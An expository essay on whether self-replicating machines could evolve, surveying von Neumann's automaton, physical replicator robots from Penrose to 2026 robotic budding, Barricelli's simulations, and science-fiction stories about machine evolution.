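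Space is the only thing that machines on the grid might compete for. Von Neumann realised that expanding groups of machines would eventually collide, and he thought these conflicts might lead to natural selection. But he also expected the collisions to cause "unforeseeable malfunctions". Selection requires some machines to still work after a collision, and he had given them no means of defending or repairing themselves.

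The automaton is fragile even when nothing collides with it, because it has no system for maintaining itself or tolerating errors. This is surprising, since von Neumann had calculated in 1949 how reliable neurons would need to be if the failure of any one were fatal. For a brain to last 60 years, a neuron could fail no more than about once in 2 × 10²⁰ firings. He doubted that neurons were anywhere near that reliable, and concluded that organisms must keep working in spite of errors, by ignoring the harmless ones and bypassing damaged regions.

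Copying errors would also be a problem. Suppose that the description of A, B and C has 100,000 symbols, that any error in it is fatal, and that each machine builds two offspring before it wears out. If B miscopies one symbol in 100,000 on average, only about 37 percent of the offspring will work. Each machine then leaves an average of 0.74 working offspring, and the population dies out. At one error in a million, about 90 percent work and each machine leaves 1.8, so the population grows. These machines could evolve only if copying were accurate enough to preserve A, B and C but still occasionally changed F.

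Even a machine that copies itself reliably may not be able to evolve much. LaBar and colleagues point out that every possible mutation could stop a replicator from copying itself, in which case it would multiply but never adapt. The few sterile programs in their Avida experiment were not necessarily that extreme. Avida's hand-written ancestor was not sterile, but it acquired new abilities in only one of ten runs.

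Von Neumann's automaton has an advantage over these programs because changes to F do not affect its copying machinery. Like the hand-written ancestor, though, it was designed by a person and never went through natural selection. *The Next Evolution* makes this point about how the machine reads its description. Since the description also specifies the unit that reads it, the language of the description could in principle evolve to specify complicated machines better. But most changes to A are fatal, and nothing in the machine's history has made it tolerant of them.

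In a follow-up experiment, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (*Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, 2015) looked at whether the way a program copies itself affects how it can evolve. They checked a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 75 that could reproduce. With random mutation turned off, 22 of these made exact copies. The other 53 each miscopied itself in the same way every time, but their offspring still worked, and their descendants eventually became exact copiers.

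Of the 75 programs, 62 formed one group and 12 another. Most of the 62 ran through their entire code again for each instruction they copied, whereas the 12 had a separate copying loop at the start. One group was better at evolving faster replication and the other at evolving new abilities. LaBar and colleagues attribute this difference to how the programs copy themselves. If the same holds for physical machines, engineers who choose a way of copying because it can be made very fast may also be limiting which new abilities the machines' descendants can evolve.

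## Robots assembled from ready-made parts that copy themselves

Von Neumann's automaton existed only on paper, but during the 1950s two scientists built physical machines that copied themselves using only a few parts. A few parts were enough because they were already complex or well shaped for the job, and because most of the copying process depended on the surroundings.

### Penrose's blocks and Jacobson's trains

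Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published three papers on self-reproducing wooden blocks between 1957 and 1959, the first with his son Roger, later a famous physicist. He wanted to know how simple the earliest forms of life could have been. Taylor and Dorin describe his simplest model, which has two kinds of block, A and B, in a narrow channel where they cannot pass each other. An A and a B can hook together as A-B or B-A, but only if both are tilted the right way. Loose blocks stand upright, so shaking the channel never links them.

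But when Penrose put in a pair already hooked together as A-B, more and more A-B pairs formed as the shaking continued. The hooks hold both blocks of the pair at a tilt. A loose block that collides with the pair tips in the same direction and can then hook onto another block that has tipped the same way. If the first pair is B-A, its blocks lean the other way, and all the new pairs are B-A too.

Penrose also designed blocks with latches that can release. In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, Adams and Lipson (2009) simulated one of these machines. A linked pair picks up a loose block on each side, and the row of four then splits in the middle. Each new pair has one old block and one new one, much as each copy of a DNA molecule keeps one old strand. Neither pair can therefore be identified as the parent. The shaking provides all the energy, and the tilted blocks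 store a little of it.

The pairs pass on a trait, since A-B pairs produce only A-B pairs. But there are only two types, one never changes into the other, and neither has an obvious advantage in copying. Penrose's most complicated models could copy chains of any length, which allows far more types. He argued that mutations could arise in such chains and natural selection could act on them, but he did not demonstrate this. He also made all the blocks himself.

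Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway for a similar experiment in 1958. Two kinds of car circulated on an oval track with several sidings. The A cars carried instructions in machinery inspired by punch cards. The B cars could detect passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson placed an A car and a B car on one siding as the "parent". The two signalled to each other and diverted first a loose A car and then a loose B car onto the next siding, where they formed an identical train.

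Jacobson's train looks more like a machine than Penrose's blocks do, but less passes from parent to offspring. Every A car already contained the instructions before it joined a train, so the parent passed on no information. If the parent's instructions had changed, the next train would still have had the original ones. Jacobson sketched versions that would copy the punch card, lay their own track, or reuse the cars of dead trains, but he built none of them. He acknowledged the limits of his models, calling them "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things.

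### What the surroundings do for the machine

The more its surroundings provide, the simpler a self-replicating machine can be. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby pointed out in 1962 that even a yawn reproduces if there are people around to catch it. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the German word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a replicator needs from outside, including materials, energy, tools, information and prefabricated parts, and he judged a replicator's independence by how complex its frame had to be. The frame for Penrose's replicator included precisely cut blocks, a channel of the right height and a person to shake the channel.

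A simple replicator that relies on its surroundings for help works in very few places. Penrose's blocks would not copy themselves on an open floor, and neither would Jacobson's trains on a track without sidings. A machine that controls more of the copying process itself has to be more complicated, but it could reproduce in a wider range of environments.

The other drawback matters more for evolution. Taylor and Dorin argue that a machine's method of reproduction can mutate only to the extent that the machine's own information specifies it. Suppose Penrose's blocks would link faster if their ends were slightly rounder. A pair with rounder ends might produce more pairs, but the new pairs would consist of whatever blocks were lying in the channel, so they would not have rounder ends unless Penrose had cut all the blocks that way. Evolution could therefore change the order of the blocks in a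 chain but not the blocks themselves. Von Neumann's machine avoids this limit by carrying a description of its whole body, but it has to be far larger.

### Strings and cubes

Saul Griffith at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for the least complicated part that could copy a message of any length. Freitas and Merkle describe his design, in which two kinds of tile, pink and blue, stand for the two values of a binary digit. Each edge of a tile is either neutral or ready to bind. Copying works roughly like a zip:

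1. A tile at the left end of the original string binds a loose tile of its own colour. The shapes of the tiles prevent pink from binding to blue at this point.
2. The new bond changes the state of neighbouring edges, so that the next tile in the original can bind a loose tile too.
3. The new tiles join each other, and the bonds to the original open behind them. At any moment only the latest tile still ties the copy to the original.
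4. After the last tile, the strings separate, and both can be copied again.

No tile has to store the whole sequence, because each responds only to its neighbours. Griffith needed only five states for this. He first built a set of Lego mechanisms with laser-cut acrylic parts, each about 3 by 4 inches, and then electromechanical tiles that float on an air table and randomly bump into one another. According to his doctoral thesis, *Growing machines*, the electromechanical tiles copied strings without help, and they assembled only after someone introduced a string to copy.

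Griffith and colleagues published the experiment in *Nature* in 2005. *Self-replicating (macro-)bots*, a blog post from the same week, explains that tiles latch together when they collide in the right orientation, and that a second step separates wrongly joined tiles. Living cells also build copies of DNA from parts that arrive at random. One advantage of this method is that many copies can form at once, because nobody has to deliver the parts in order.

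These strings have better heredity than Penrose's pairs or Jacobson's trains. Five tiles can form 32 different sequences, and 20 tiles can form more than a million. If the error correction missed a wrong tile, the new string would pass the mistake on to its own copies. However, the sequence has almost no effect on how a string behaves. A string of mostly pink tiles might copy faster if pink tiles were plentiful, and a short string might finish before a long one, but selection would have little else to act on.

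In his thesis, Griffith showed that a chain of square tiles can fold into any flat shape made of square pixels, and he folded chains into the letters M, I and T. He suggested that a system with four kinds of tile, each with seven states, could copy a string and then fold it into any three-dimensional structure. The string's sequence would then determine the body, and some bodies might collect more tiles than others. But this was a proposal that combined separate experiments, and people would still have had to make every tile, including its electronics.

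The other self-copying machine in *Nature* that year came from Cornell University. Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, built it from cubes about 10 centimetres on a side. Each cube weighed 625 grams and was split diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from two feeding points, and stacked them into a second tower. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the copying took two and a half minutes and that the unfinished tower helped build itself.

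The Cornell robot moves more like an animal than Griffith's tiles do, but it is no better than Jacobson's train at passing traits to its copies. Each cube came with a microprocessor that already held the step-by-step instructions, so reprogramming one tower would not have changed the cubes waiting at the feeding points. The robot also took its power from the table and, according to The Engineer, could not replicate unless the experimenters kept supplying cubes.

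Two years later, Zykov's group used evolution to design replicators, but the robots themselves did not evolve. Zyga reports that a computer program first searched for flat arrangements of cubes that might copy themselves, then for the movements they would need. It found three arrangements that could build complete replicas. The program generated the variation and the engineers decided what counted as success, as in other experiments that breed robots for performance.

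### A graded measure

Adams and Lipson turned the Cornell group's view of self-replication as a matter of degree into a formula. To calculate the score, one imagines two nearly identical environments, one of which contains a single copy of the machine while the other contains none. Then

self-replicability = log (amount of the machine over time in the first environment ÷ amount over time in the second),

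taken over an unlimited future. If adding the machine makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the result is zero. A machine that somehow prevents others like it from appearing gets a negative score. If the machine can never arise unless someone puts it there, the score is infinite, and this is the case for Penrose's blocks as he designed them.

To get a finite score, Adams and Lipson simulated blocks with slightly rounded ends. Two upright blocks then had a 1 percent chance per collision of wobbling into a linked pair, which could lean either way. Each round of collisions started at the left end of the row and travelled to the right before bouncing back. The simulations began with one right-leaning block in different places, and ended when no upright blocks were left:

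| Starting position | Final share leaning right, 25 blocks | Final share leaning right, 400 blocks | Self-replicability, 400 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Middle | 98% | 85% | 0.53 |
| Right end | 95% | 62% | 0.22 |
| No leaning block | 50% | 50% | – |

The score varies threefold between rows, even though the blocks are the same. A leaning block at the left end converts its neighbours before they can wobble, but when the leaning block is at the right end of a long row, many blocks have already paired up by accident. This supports the idea that self-replication is a property of a machine together with its surroundings.

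The measure also allows some comparisons without calculation. If a four-cube robot and an eight-cube robot copied themselves equally fast, the eight-cube robot would score higher, because loose cubes are less likely to form it by chance.

Adams and Lipson deliberately ignore who does the work, so a person who refills a feeding point counts the same as a natural supply of cubes. The roboticists Lee and Chirikjian, by contrast, call a machine "replicating" but not "self-replicating" if an outside agent controls any of the process. Their rule seems closer to what most people mean by "self-replicating". We learn little about evolution from either approach. Jacobson's train might score very well on Adams and Lipson's scale without passing anything on to its copies.

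### Clusters of living cells

Living cells are far more capable parts than cubes. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took cells from frog embryos and let them form small clusters, which swim by beating the hairs on their surface. In a dish of loose stem cells, these clusters pushed the cells into piles. Large enough piles grew into new swimming clusters, which could push more cells together. The process usually died out within two generations. A computer search for better shapes found a C-shaped cluster, which swept up cells more effectively and kept the process going for up to four generations.

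Every cell contains a complete frog genome, but the genomes in a new cluster come from the loose cells, which the researchers had taken from embryos. The parent cluster only pushes these cells together. Its shape isn't passed on either, since a pile of cells rounds itself into a ball whether a C-shaped cluster or a round one made the pile. A mutation that made one cluster a better swimmer would therefore be lost with that cluster, even though the same mutation in a frog could pass to its tadpoles.

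### Robots that absorb and shed parts

More recent robots can also use spare parts to grow and repair themselves. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, without help from any machine except robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy, and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

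These robots are built from Truss Links, bars that weigh 280 grams each and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end has a magnetic ball that turns freely, so links can join at many angles. Each link has its own motors, batteries, microcontroller and Wi-Fi connection, and its materials cost more than $200. A link can detach by pulling its magnets back inside their shells.

A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. The main experiment began with six of them on a sloping, carpeted course 3.9 metres long:

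1. Three links formed a triangle and three formed a three-pointed star. Both shapes can steer.
2. The triangle joined up with the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges.
4. The tetrahedron toppled its way to a seventh link, picked it up, and used it as a walking stick.

The walking stick increased the tetrahedron's speed down a 10-degree slope by 66.5 percent, from about 11 to about 18 centimetres a minute. Each step covered less ground, 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The gait was also much less reliable. The distance per step varied by about 75 percent of its average, compared with 2 percent for the plain tetrahedron, and the robot tended to turn off course. Wyder and colleagues left out stretches where a robot got stuck, so the figures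 describe its speed only when it is moving freely.

In another test, the tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. Links are programmed to contract and let go when their batteries run low, and the researchers triggered this routine in the seventh link after the robot had attached itself to a spare. The link dropped off and rolled down the slope. The robot then toppled over twice, picked up the spare and walked on, about six minutes after the test began. The system can maintain itself this way only by swapping whole modules, since it cannot repair a motor or recharge a dead link.

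A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting prepared sequences of movements. To test the links without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which six links moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of them, helped by starting positions that favoured it. The tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues conclude that more runs would eventually have produced one, and that links could grow even if they acted randomly. That may be true, but zero in 2,000 would also be the expected result if the chance were one in a million. With the physical robot, the operator needed 37 attempts to learn the manoeuvre and adjust the course, and succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

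One tetrahedron can make the next one easier to build. In the final experiment, a tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a platform above a triangle and a star that had joined at one point. It lowered its stick through a slot, attached it to that point, and lifted. The star's two free legs could then reach the triangle's other corners, which completed a new tetrahedron. It took 61 trials to find a workable setup, which then succeeded in three of ten attempts.

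This comes close to reproduction, but the new robot did not inherit the walking stick, an improvement the helper had gained during its life, and would have had to find a seventh link for itself. Wyder and colleagues describe such platforms as a physical counterpart to self-improving artificial intelligence, but so far people have chosen the improvements. The walking stick resembles one that Lipson and Jordan Pollack found earlier in their work on automatically designed robots.

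### Robotic budding

In October 2026, Lipson's laboratory, by then at Columbia University, reported robots that produce complete copies of themselves from loose modules. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a single kind of module made of two triangular segments and two motorised joints. Each module has its own battery and microcontroller, and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite", and five make a "seal" with a pair of rear flippers.

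To copy a seal, the researchers scatter five spare modules around it. An operator watches and uses a web browser to send the seal one command at a time to step forward, turn left or turn right. The seal shuffles up to each spare module until the magnets snap together. Once it has collected all five, the new modules fold from a flat layout into a three-dimensional seal while still attached to the parent. The operator then triggers a prepared sequence in which the two bodies pull against each other until the magnets between them separate.

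The parent's body does the moving, collecting and pulling apart, but a person decides where it goes and judges by eye whether each module has docked. By Lee and Chirikjian's rule, the seal replicates but does not self-replicate. The Cornell tower of 2005 needed less human control, because it ran its program unaided once people had filled the feeding points. The new work improves on earlier work by allowing the parts to be scattered and the same module to be used for two different bodies.

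Zhang and colleagues report one successful copy of each robot, using ten modules in total for the seals and six for the trilobites. They give no success rate because they have not yet run a series of trials. The operator steered the new seal through a few turns to show that it could move. Nobody has tested whether the new seal can copy itself, which is a significant gap because a lineage needs at least a second generation.

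The study is unusually precise about what counts as a copy. Parent and offspring must have the same number of modules, connected in the same pattern. This is necessary but not enough, since a flat seal and a folded one have the same connections. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the share of modules that end up on their own side, meaning old modules in the parent and new ones in the offspring. This share is 1 for the seal, so they compare the process to budding. It would be one half for Penrose's row of four blocks, which splits down the middle.

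The offspring has the same shape as its parent, but it's doubtful whether it inherits that shape, because the plan for a seal is in the operator's commands and the prepared sequences. Seals and trilobites use the same modules, so it seems an operator could in principle steer a trilobite into building a seal. A parent fitted with stronger magnets would still produce offspring with ordinary ones, because people make the modules and the parent only collects them.

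### Could simple replicators become complex?

A replicator as simple as Penrose's blocks might be enough to start with, if evolution could then improve it. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, tested a version of this idea in software. In 1953 he joined von Neumann's group at Princeton and worked night shifts on its computer, which ran defence calculations during the day. Unlike von Neumann, he took copying for granted and studied how the copies would evolve.

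Barricelli's world was a row of 512 squares, each empty or holding a whole number. In his earliest experiments, which he did by hand on graph paper, each number copied itself repeatedly, and a collision between two numbers could produce a different one. The numbers met the basic conditions for evolution, which are variation, inheritance and competition, and they did adapt. But Barricelli saw that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

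He therefore changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another. In one version, a number *n* moves *n* squares, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If another number *m* stood in the square where it lands, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started, and the same test applies to that square. Identical numbers that land on the same square merge, while different ones cancel out. A single number on its own just moves along, but some groups can reproduce. Here is one of Barricelli's patterns over two steps, with dots for empty squares:

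| Step | Contents of the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 |
| 1 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 −3 1 −3 |
| 2 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 · · −3 |

In the first step, for example, the 5 moves five squares to the right, onto a square that had held a −3. A second 5 therefore appears three squares to the left of the first one's starting point, where it begins a new copy of the pattern. After two steps there are two complete patterns and the start of a third.

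Barricelli saw such groups form spontaneously, mutate, exchange numbers, repair damage and live as parasites. He made successful groups from different stages of a run compete, and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. But at first, a single kind would take over the world within a few hundred generations, and nothing further happened. He avoided this by using different rules in different regions and moving material between separate worlds every 200 or 500 generations. Even then, evolution slowed in the later stages, and he stopped the experiment at generation 5,000.

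In 1959 and 1960 he gave the groups a task besides reproduction. When two competed for a square, they played Tac Tix, a relative of the game Nim, and the winner got the square. A fixed rule translated sixteen of a group's numbers into a strategy. In several runs, more of the groups came to play with at least some skill, measured on a scale where human beginners score 1 or 2 in their first five games. Results varied, however, and in one run a parasite that could hardly play stopped its hosts from improving further.

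These experiments make it plausible that simple replicators can evolve new abilities, but not that they would keep doing so. Taylor and Dorin point to two obstacles. Barricelli's groups could not carry arbitrary information, because most changes to a pattern stop it from reproducing. The experimenter had also fixed what their numbers meant, so a group that mastered Tac Tix had nothing else to learn. Penrose's long chains can carry any sequence, but the sequence has no effect on how well they copy. In *Evolvable Self-Replicating Molecules in an Artificial Chemistry*, Hutton later simulated DNA-like chains that arise from a random soup and whose mutants can outperform their parents, so at least in software, chains can carry any sequence and have it affect how well they copy.

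Physical robots, unlike Barricelli's numbers, would also have to be paid for and built. At $200 per Truss Link, the 6,000 links in a thousand tetrahedra would cost more than a million dollars, and somebody would have to build them all. Three of ten attempts succeeded with a person at the controls, and at that rate even a few dozen generations would be a major undertaking.

Barricelli returned to the subject in 1987, at the age of 75. He suggested that his groups should be able to build their own structures, such as membranes, and so control the conditions around them under the general laws of their world, without a special game. He left this for a future programmer to try.

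## Machine evolution in science fiction from Čapek to Hogan

Fiction writers could imagine what would happen if machines copied themselves for thousands or millions of years, without having to build the machines or wait. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, follows the theme through American pulp magazines from the 1920s and finds it common by the 1960s. A story is not evidence about real machines, because its author decides how it ends. But it can work as a thought experiment if the author makes clear how the machines reproduce, how they differ from one another, and what determines which of them survive, because readers can then check whether the ending follows from those assumptions.

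### The secret formula in *R.U.R.*

The plot of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, depends on who holds the instructions for making robots. A factory mass-produces human-shaped workers from biochemical materials. The robots do most of this work themselves, so, as Taylor and Dorin point out, they come close to reproducing as a group, like the machines in Butler's *Erewhon*. But they lack the formula for the living material, which the founder, Rossum, wrote down before his death and his successors keep in a safe. Then a scientist at the factory gives some robots more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise people and rise up. Without the formula, the robots will die out once the existing ones fail. The people inside the besieged factory hope to trade it for their lives, but the director's wife has already burned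 it.

In von Neumann's terms, the robots have a constructor but are missing part of the description. Withholding one essential item is an easy way to limit a population of replicators. *The Next Evolution* finds that Čapek was the only early writer to consider at any length whether people could control how robots reproduce. Withholding the formula limits how many robots there can be in future, but does not restrain those that already exist. The robots also do not evolve, because nothing that happens to one affects how the factory makes the next. A human designer made the change that led to the revolt.

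The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén imagined people giving this control away. According to Taylor, the people in his novel *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) decide that computers would look after themselves more reliably than people do, so they design a supercomputer that can reproduce.

### Machines that design their successors

In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) and John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines evolve without human designers. Wright's machines eventually no longer need people to service them. They reproduce and design their own offspring, and Wright treats their takeover as the next stage of evolution. Campbell's machines live peacefully with people until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines respond by designing a super-intelligent machine, which leads to a better one, and so on until the last of the series drives the invaders off.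 By then no humans are left, though one of the last two had consoled himself that machine evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

Campbell calls this evolution, but there is no population of competing variants. Each machine leads to the next, and the only test is whether it can beat the invaders. Intelligence rises because Campbell assumes that a clever machine can always design a cleverer one, and do so quickly. The speed matters a lot. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns take only two years in total. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the tenth alone takes 512 years.

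Campbell's machines also have no reason to fear what they build. Edmond Hamilton had already written about a machine that does in "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an artificial brain escapes from its inventor and builds giant robots. The brain gives them some intelligence but is careful not to repeat its inventor's mistake of building a machine powerful enough to revolt. A machine that distrusts its successors may prefer to keep them stupid, so self-design need not raise intelligence.

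Philip K. Dick combined self-design with something closer to natural selection in "Second Variety" (1953). In a long war between East and West, the Western side builds killer robots that become too dangerous for anyone to go near, so it leaves their factories to build and redesign them without human help. The factories begin to produce models that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers let them into their bunkers out of pity.

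The factories create the variants and the soldiers select among them, because a model stops getting in once the soldiers have learned to recognise it. The models therefore become more like human beings. By the end of the story, the different models have begun to make weapons against one another. If that conflict became the main one, a human face would be of little use, and selection would favour other traits.

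### Crabs that run out of metal

In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer named Cookling lands on a small equatorial island with ten crates and an assistant, Bud, who tells the story. Seven crates are full of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days spreading the metal around the island, piling some in mixed heaps, sorting some by kind and burying some. The last crate contains a metal crab that weighs no more than ten pounds, with six claws, two pairs of tentacles and a mirror on its back that turns towards the sun. Cookling says he has come to test Darwin's theory.

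The crab builds another crab from the metal, and both go on building. The copies are not quite exact, and Cookling expects the best of them to survive the competition. He wants to use the survivors as a weapon that would eat an enemy's tanks and guns. When the metal runs short, the crabs take one another apart for material. Larger crabs win these fights until a single huge one is left, and it kills Cookling for the metal in his false teeth.

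The shortage would come very quickly. If each of the seven crates holds 200 kilograms, together they hold enough for about 310 crabs of the original size. Starting from one crab, the population would reach that number in a little over eight doublings. Copying errors would have hardly any time to accumulate before the fighting began.

From then on, the total amount of metal is fixed, so larger crabs mean fewer crabs. There is enough metal for 31 crabs averaging 45 kilograms, or for two averaging 700. Selection for size therefore shrinks the population until only one crab is left and selection ends. That crab could build another only by giving up part of itself. If more metal had kept arriving, small crabs that copied themselves quickly might have done better than large ones that fought well.

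Cookling also made a mistake about what he was selecting for. He wanted crabs that would be good at destroying an army's equipment, but the crabs that succeeded on the island were the ones that could overpower other crabs. He only supplied the metal and watched, whereas a cattle breeder who wants more milk keeps the calves of the best milkers.

Dick used a shortage in a different way in "Autofac" (1955). After a war, a network of automatic factories keeps delivering goods to the surviving people and uses up the raw materials they need to rebuild. The people cannot switch the factories off, so they pile up tungsten, which the factories lack, where two factories will both try to collect it, and the factories go to war over it. The story ends with a damaged factory shooting out capsules of tiny machinery that can grow into new factories, some of them apparently bound for space. The factories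 fight over one scarce metal, however plentiful everything else is. Dick describes no inherited differences between them, so the war could destroy some factories without making the descendants of the others any better at fighting.

### The swarms of Regis III

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), machines fight one another for far longer than Dneprov's crabs and end up tiny. The crew of a spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship, and encounters swarms of metal "flies". Lauda, a scientist on board, proposes that the flies descend from automata on a ship from another civilisation that landed there millions of years ago. The passengers died, but the automata survived, fought the planet's animals and one another, and evolved. *The Possibility of Community?*, an article about the novel and its adaptations, calls this "inanimate evolution"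 or "necroevolution". The original automata were intelligent machines programmed to survive and keep their internal state stable, and their descendants survived by becoming simpler.

A single fly can do little, but under threat the flies gather into clouds and generate electromagnetic fields strong enough to wipe out people's memories, leaving them as helpless as infants. The fields also affect electronic brains. After a long battle with a cloud, the crew's most powerful war machine, the Cyclops, turns on its own side.

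The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, argues that the flies are small because they run on sunlight and a smaller machine needs less of it. Geometry supports this up to a point. A machine a tenth as long as another of the same shape has a hundredth of the surface for catching light but only a thousandth of the mass, so it gets ten times as much light per kilogram.

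But redwoods also run on sunlight, and they grow enormous partly because a taller tree can take its neighbours' light. Large automata could have shaded the flies, or unfolded thin panels to catch more light. The war probably explains more than the sunlight does. A large automaton may take years to replace and can be lost in a single attack, whereas a cloud that loses half its flies can keep fighting while the survivors build replacements. A complicated brain is also a weakness against an enemy that can erase it.

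Hayles observes that the flies are almost identical and easily replaced, so only the swarm matters for survival. But if each fly copied itself, selection would favor flies that stayed out of dangerous fights, and these would multiply until too few flies defended the swarm. Honeybee colonies largely avoid this problem because the workers rarely breed and the bees they defend are close relatives. Lem's swarms could avoid it if each built its flies from a common plan, since selection would then act on whole swarms. Lem does not say enough about how the flies reproduce to show whether this happens.

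Hayles also argues that later research has confirmed Lem's idea that a swarm needs only a few simple rules. In computer simulations, fish form realistic schools when each one responds only to the four or five nearest to it. This makes the flies' coordination believable. But programmers wrote the rules for the simulated fish, so the simulations are not evidence that evolution would produce such machines.

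Lem compared biological and technological evolution directly in a chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays. Its translator, Zylinska (2013), connects him with the view that evolution has no plan, runs into many dead ends and cannot be expected to lead to intelligence. Lem returned to the subject in "The Upside-Down Evolution" (1983), an imaginary history in which armies replace large, expensive weapons with swarms of artificial insects, because most fighting requires no more intelligence than an insect has. In *Peace on Earth* (1987), governments move their arms race to the Moon and leave the weapons there to develop by themselves.

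### Damaged records on Titan

James P. Hogan gave the fullest account of machine heredity in *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), a novel that drew on NASA's study of self-replicating factories. About a million years ago, an alien civilisation sends out automatic ships to build factories on other worlds. Radiation from an exploding star damages one ship, which lands on Saturn's moon Titan. Its robots mine the ground and build factories that make more robots, as the designers intended. But the damage has corrupted the manufacturing records, so the factories begin to build robots from faulty instructions.

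In Hogan's scheme, the robots carry instructions for their own manufacture to the factories. Some have only part of the set, so a factory has to combine the instructions from two robots, and the new robot inherits a mixture. Errors and mixing produce variation. The robots then compete for parts, energy and time in the factories, and some live by dismantling others. Machines come to fill the places of plants and animals. One kind, the Taloids, become intelligent, develop a society like that of medieval Europe, and worship the Lifemaker, who they believe created them.

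Each robot's reproduction is scaffolded, like a virus's, but robots and factories together form a system that makes all its own parts from local materials. A line of robots that took up factory time without delivering ore would multiply at first, but the factories it used would run out of metal. Robots that kept their factories supplied might therefore outcompete it in the long run, if each factory mostly built the robots that served it.

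Hogan's system could survive faulty instructions better than von Neumann's single automaton because it starts with many kinds of robot. A faulty record for one kind of digger does not stop the factory from building the others, so an altered design can fail without ending the whole population. It would still be remarkable if the radiation left the factories' control programs working while damaging so many of the robots' records.

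### When intelligence pays

When machines have to fight for survival, the most intelligent one wins in Campbell's story, while in Lem's the winners are small, simple machines that can hardly think. Each outcome depends mostly on what is scarce and what threatens the machines. *Not Welcome Here* (2023), an essay in *Science Fiction Studies*, reads Lem's novels as a criticism of how narrowly people imagine minds elsewhere in the universe. In this reading, engineering and the range of designs open to evolution are the fixed points for comparison.

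| Story | What is scarce | Main threat | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Evolution" | Nothing important | Invaders with superior weapons | The most intelligent machine |
| "Second Variety" | Ways into the bunkers | Soldiers who recognise robots | The best imitation of a person |
| "Crabs on the Island" | Metal | Other crabs | The largest crab |
| *The Invincible* | Energy | Other automata | Swarms of small, simple machines |
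| *Code of the Lifemaker* | Parts and factory time | Rivals and scavengers | Many kinds of machine, one of them intelligent |

Intelligence must improve a machine's chance of survival enough to make up for the extra material it requires. Suppose a clever machine needs ten times as much material as a simple one and both draw on the same limited supply. Each clever machine then takes the place of ten simple ones, so the clever kind can keep up only if its members are ten times as likely to survive long enough to replace themselves. If a simple machine has a 5 percent chance of doing so, a clever one needs a 50 percent chance, which good foresight might achieve. If a simple machine has a 20 percent chance, a clever one would need 200 percent, which is impossible.

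Campbell gives his machines all the materials they need and an enemy that better science can defeat. Lem makes energy scarce and lets the enemy attack the brain itself, so a clever machine needs more energy and is no safer. Both endings are reasonable given these assumptions. Energy and metal are also limited on Dneprov's island, but the crabs there get metal from each other's bodies, so strength matters more than efficiency.

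Life on Earth supports Lem more than Hayles allows. She writes that the most intelligent species has tended to do best, though it needs a long childhood and heavy investment in each individual. But bacteria and insects are far more numerous than people and have existed for much longer. Humans evolved alongside bacteria without replacing them. Campbell and Lem each have one kind of machine take over, whereas Hogan's Titan has many kinds living in different ways, which is more like what evolution has produced so far. If machines did evolve in the open, such a mixture seems more likely than a general trend towards either intelligence or simplicity.

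### What the writers take for granted

Most of these writers assume that the machines can make all their own parts. C. L. Moore and Henry Kuttner cover the whole subject in a few lines of "Two-Handed Engine" (1955), where machines survive the collapse of human society by mining and refining raw materials, casting parts, making fuel and repairing themselves. Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) is an exception. Its robots have outlived humankind and try to build more of their kind before they corrode, but fail.

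Dneprov's crabs lack material closure, since people brought the metal to the island. Production closure is also doubtful, because the mirror on the first crab's back has a dark-red crystal at its centre that could not be made from iron, copper and zinc alone. The crabs would have to make the crystal from sand or seawater, with equipment that fits inside a ten-pound body.

Making all their own parts is hardest for Lem's flies. Small machines need little energy, but their parts, like microchips, may take far larger equipment to make, and a fly that had to carry its own factory could not stay small. Bacteria are tiny and make all their own parts, but they do it by chemistry, with molecules that largely fold and assemble themselves. Lem's flies would need a comparable process for metal parts, or larger machines somewhere on the planet to build them.

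The other common assumption is that useful variation keeps arising. The copying errors in Dneprov's story might give a crab a slightly longer claw, but it is hard to see how they would give it a new kind of organ. Good manufacturing would remove even these small differences. Taylor describes Frigyes Karinthy's novel *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), in which six or seven machines assemble each new one and can check every part for faults. These checks would make the machines reliable, but they would also remove so much variation that the machines would hardly evolve.

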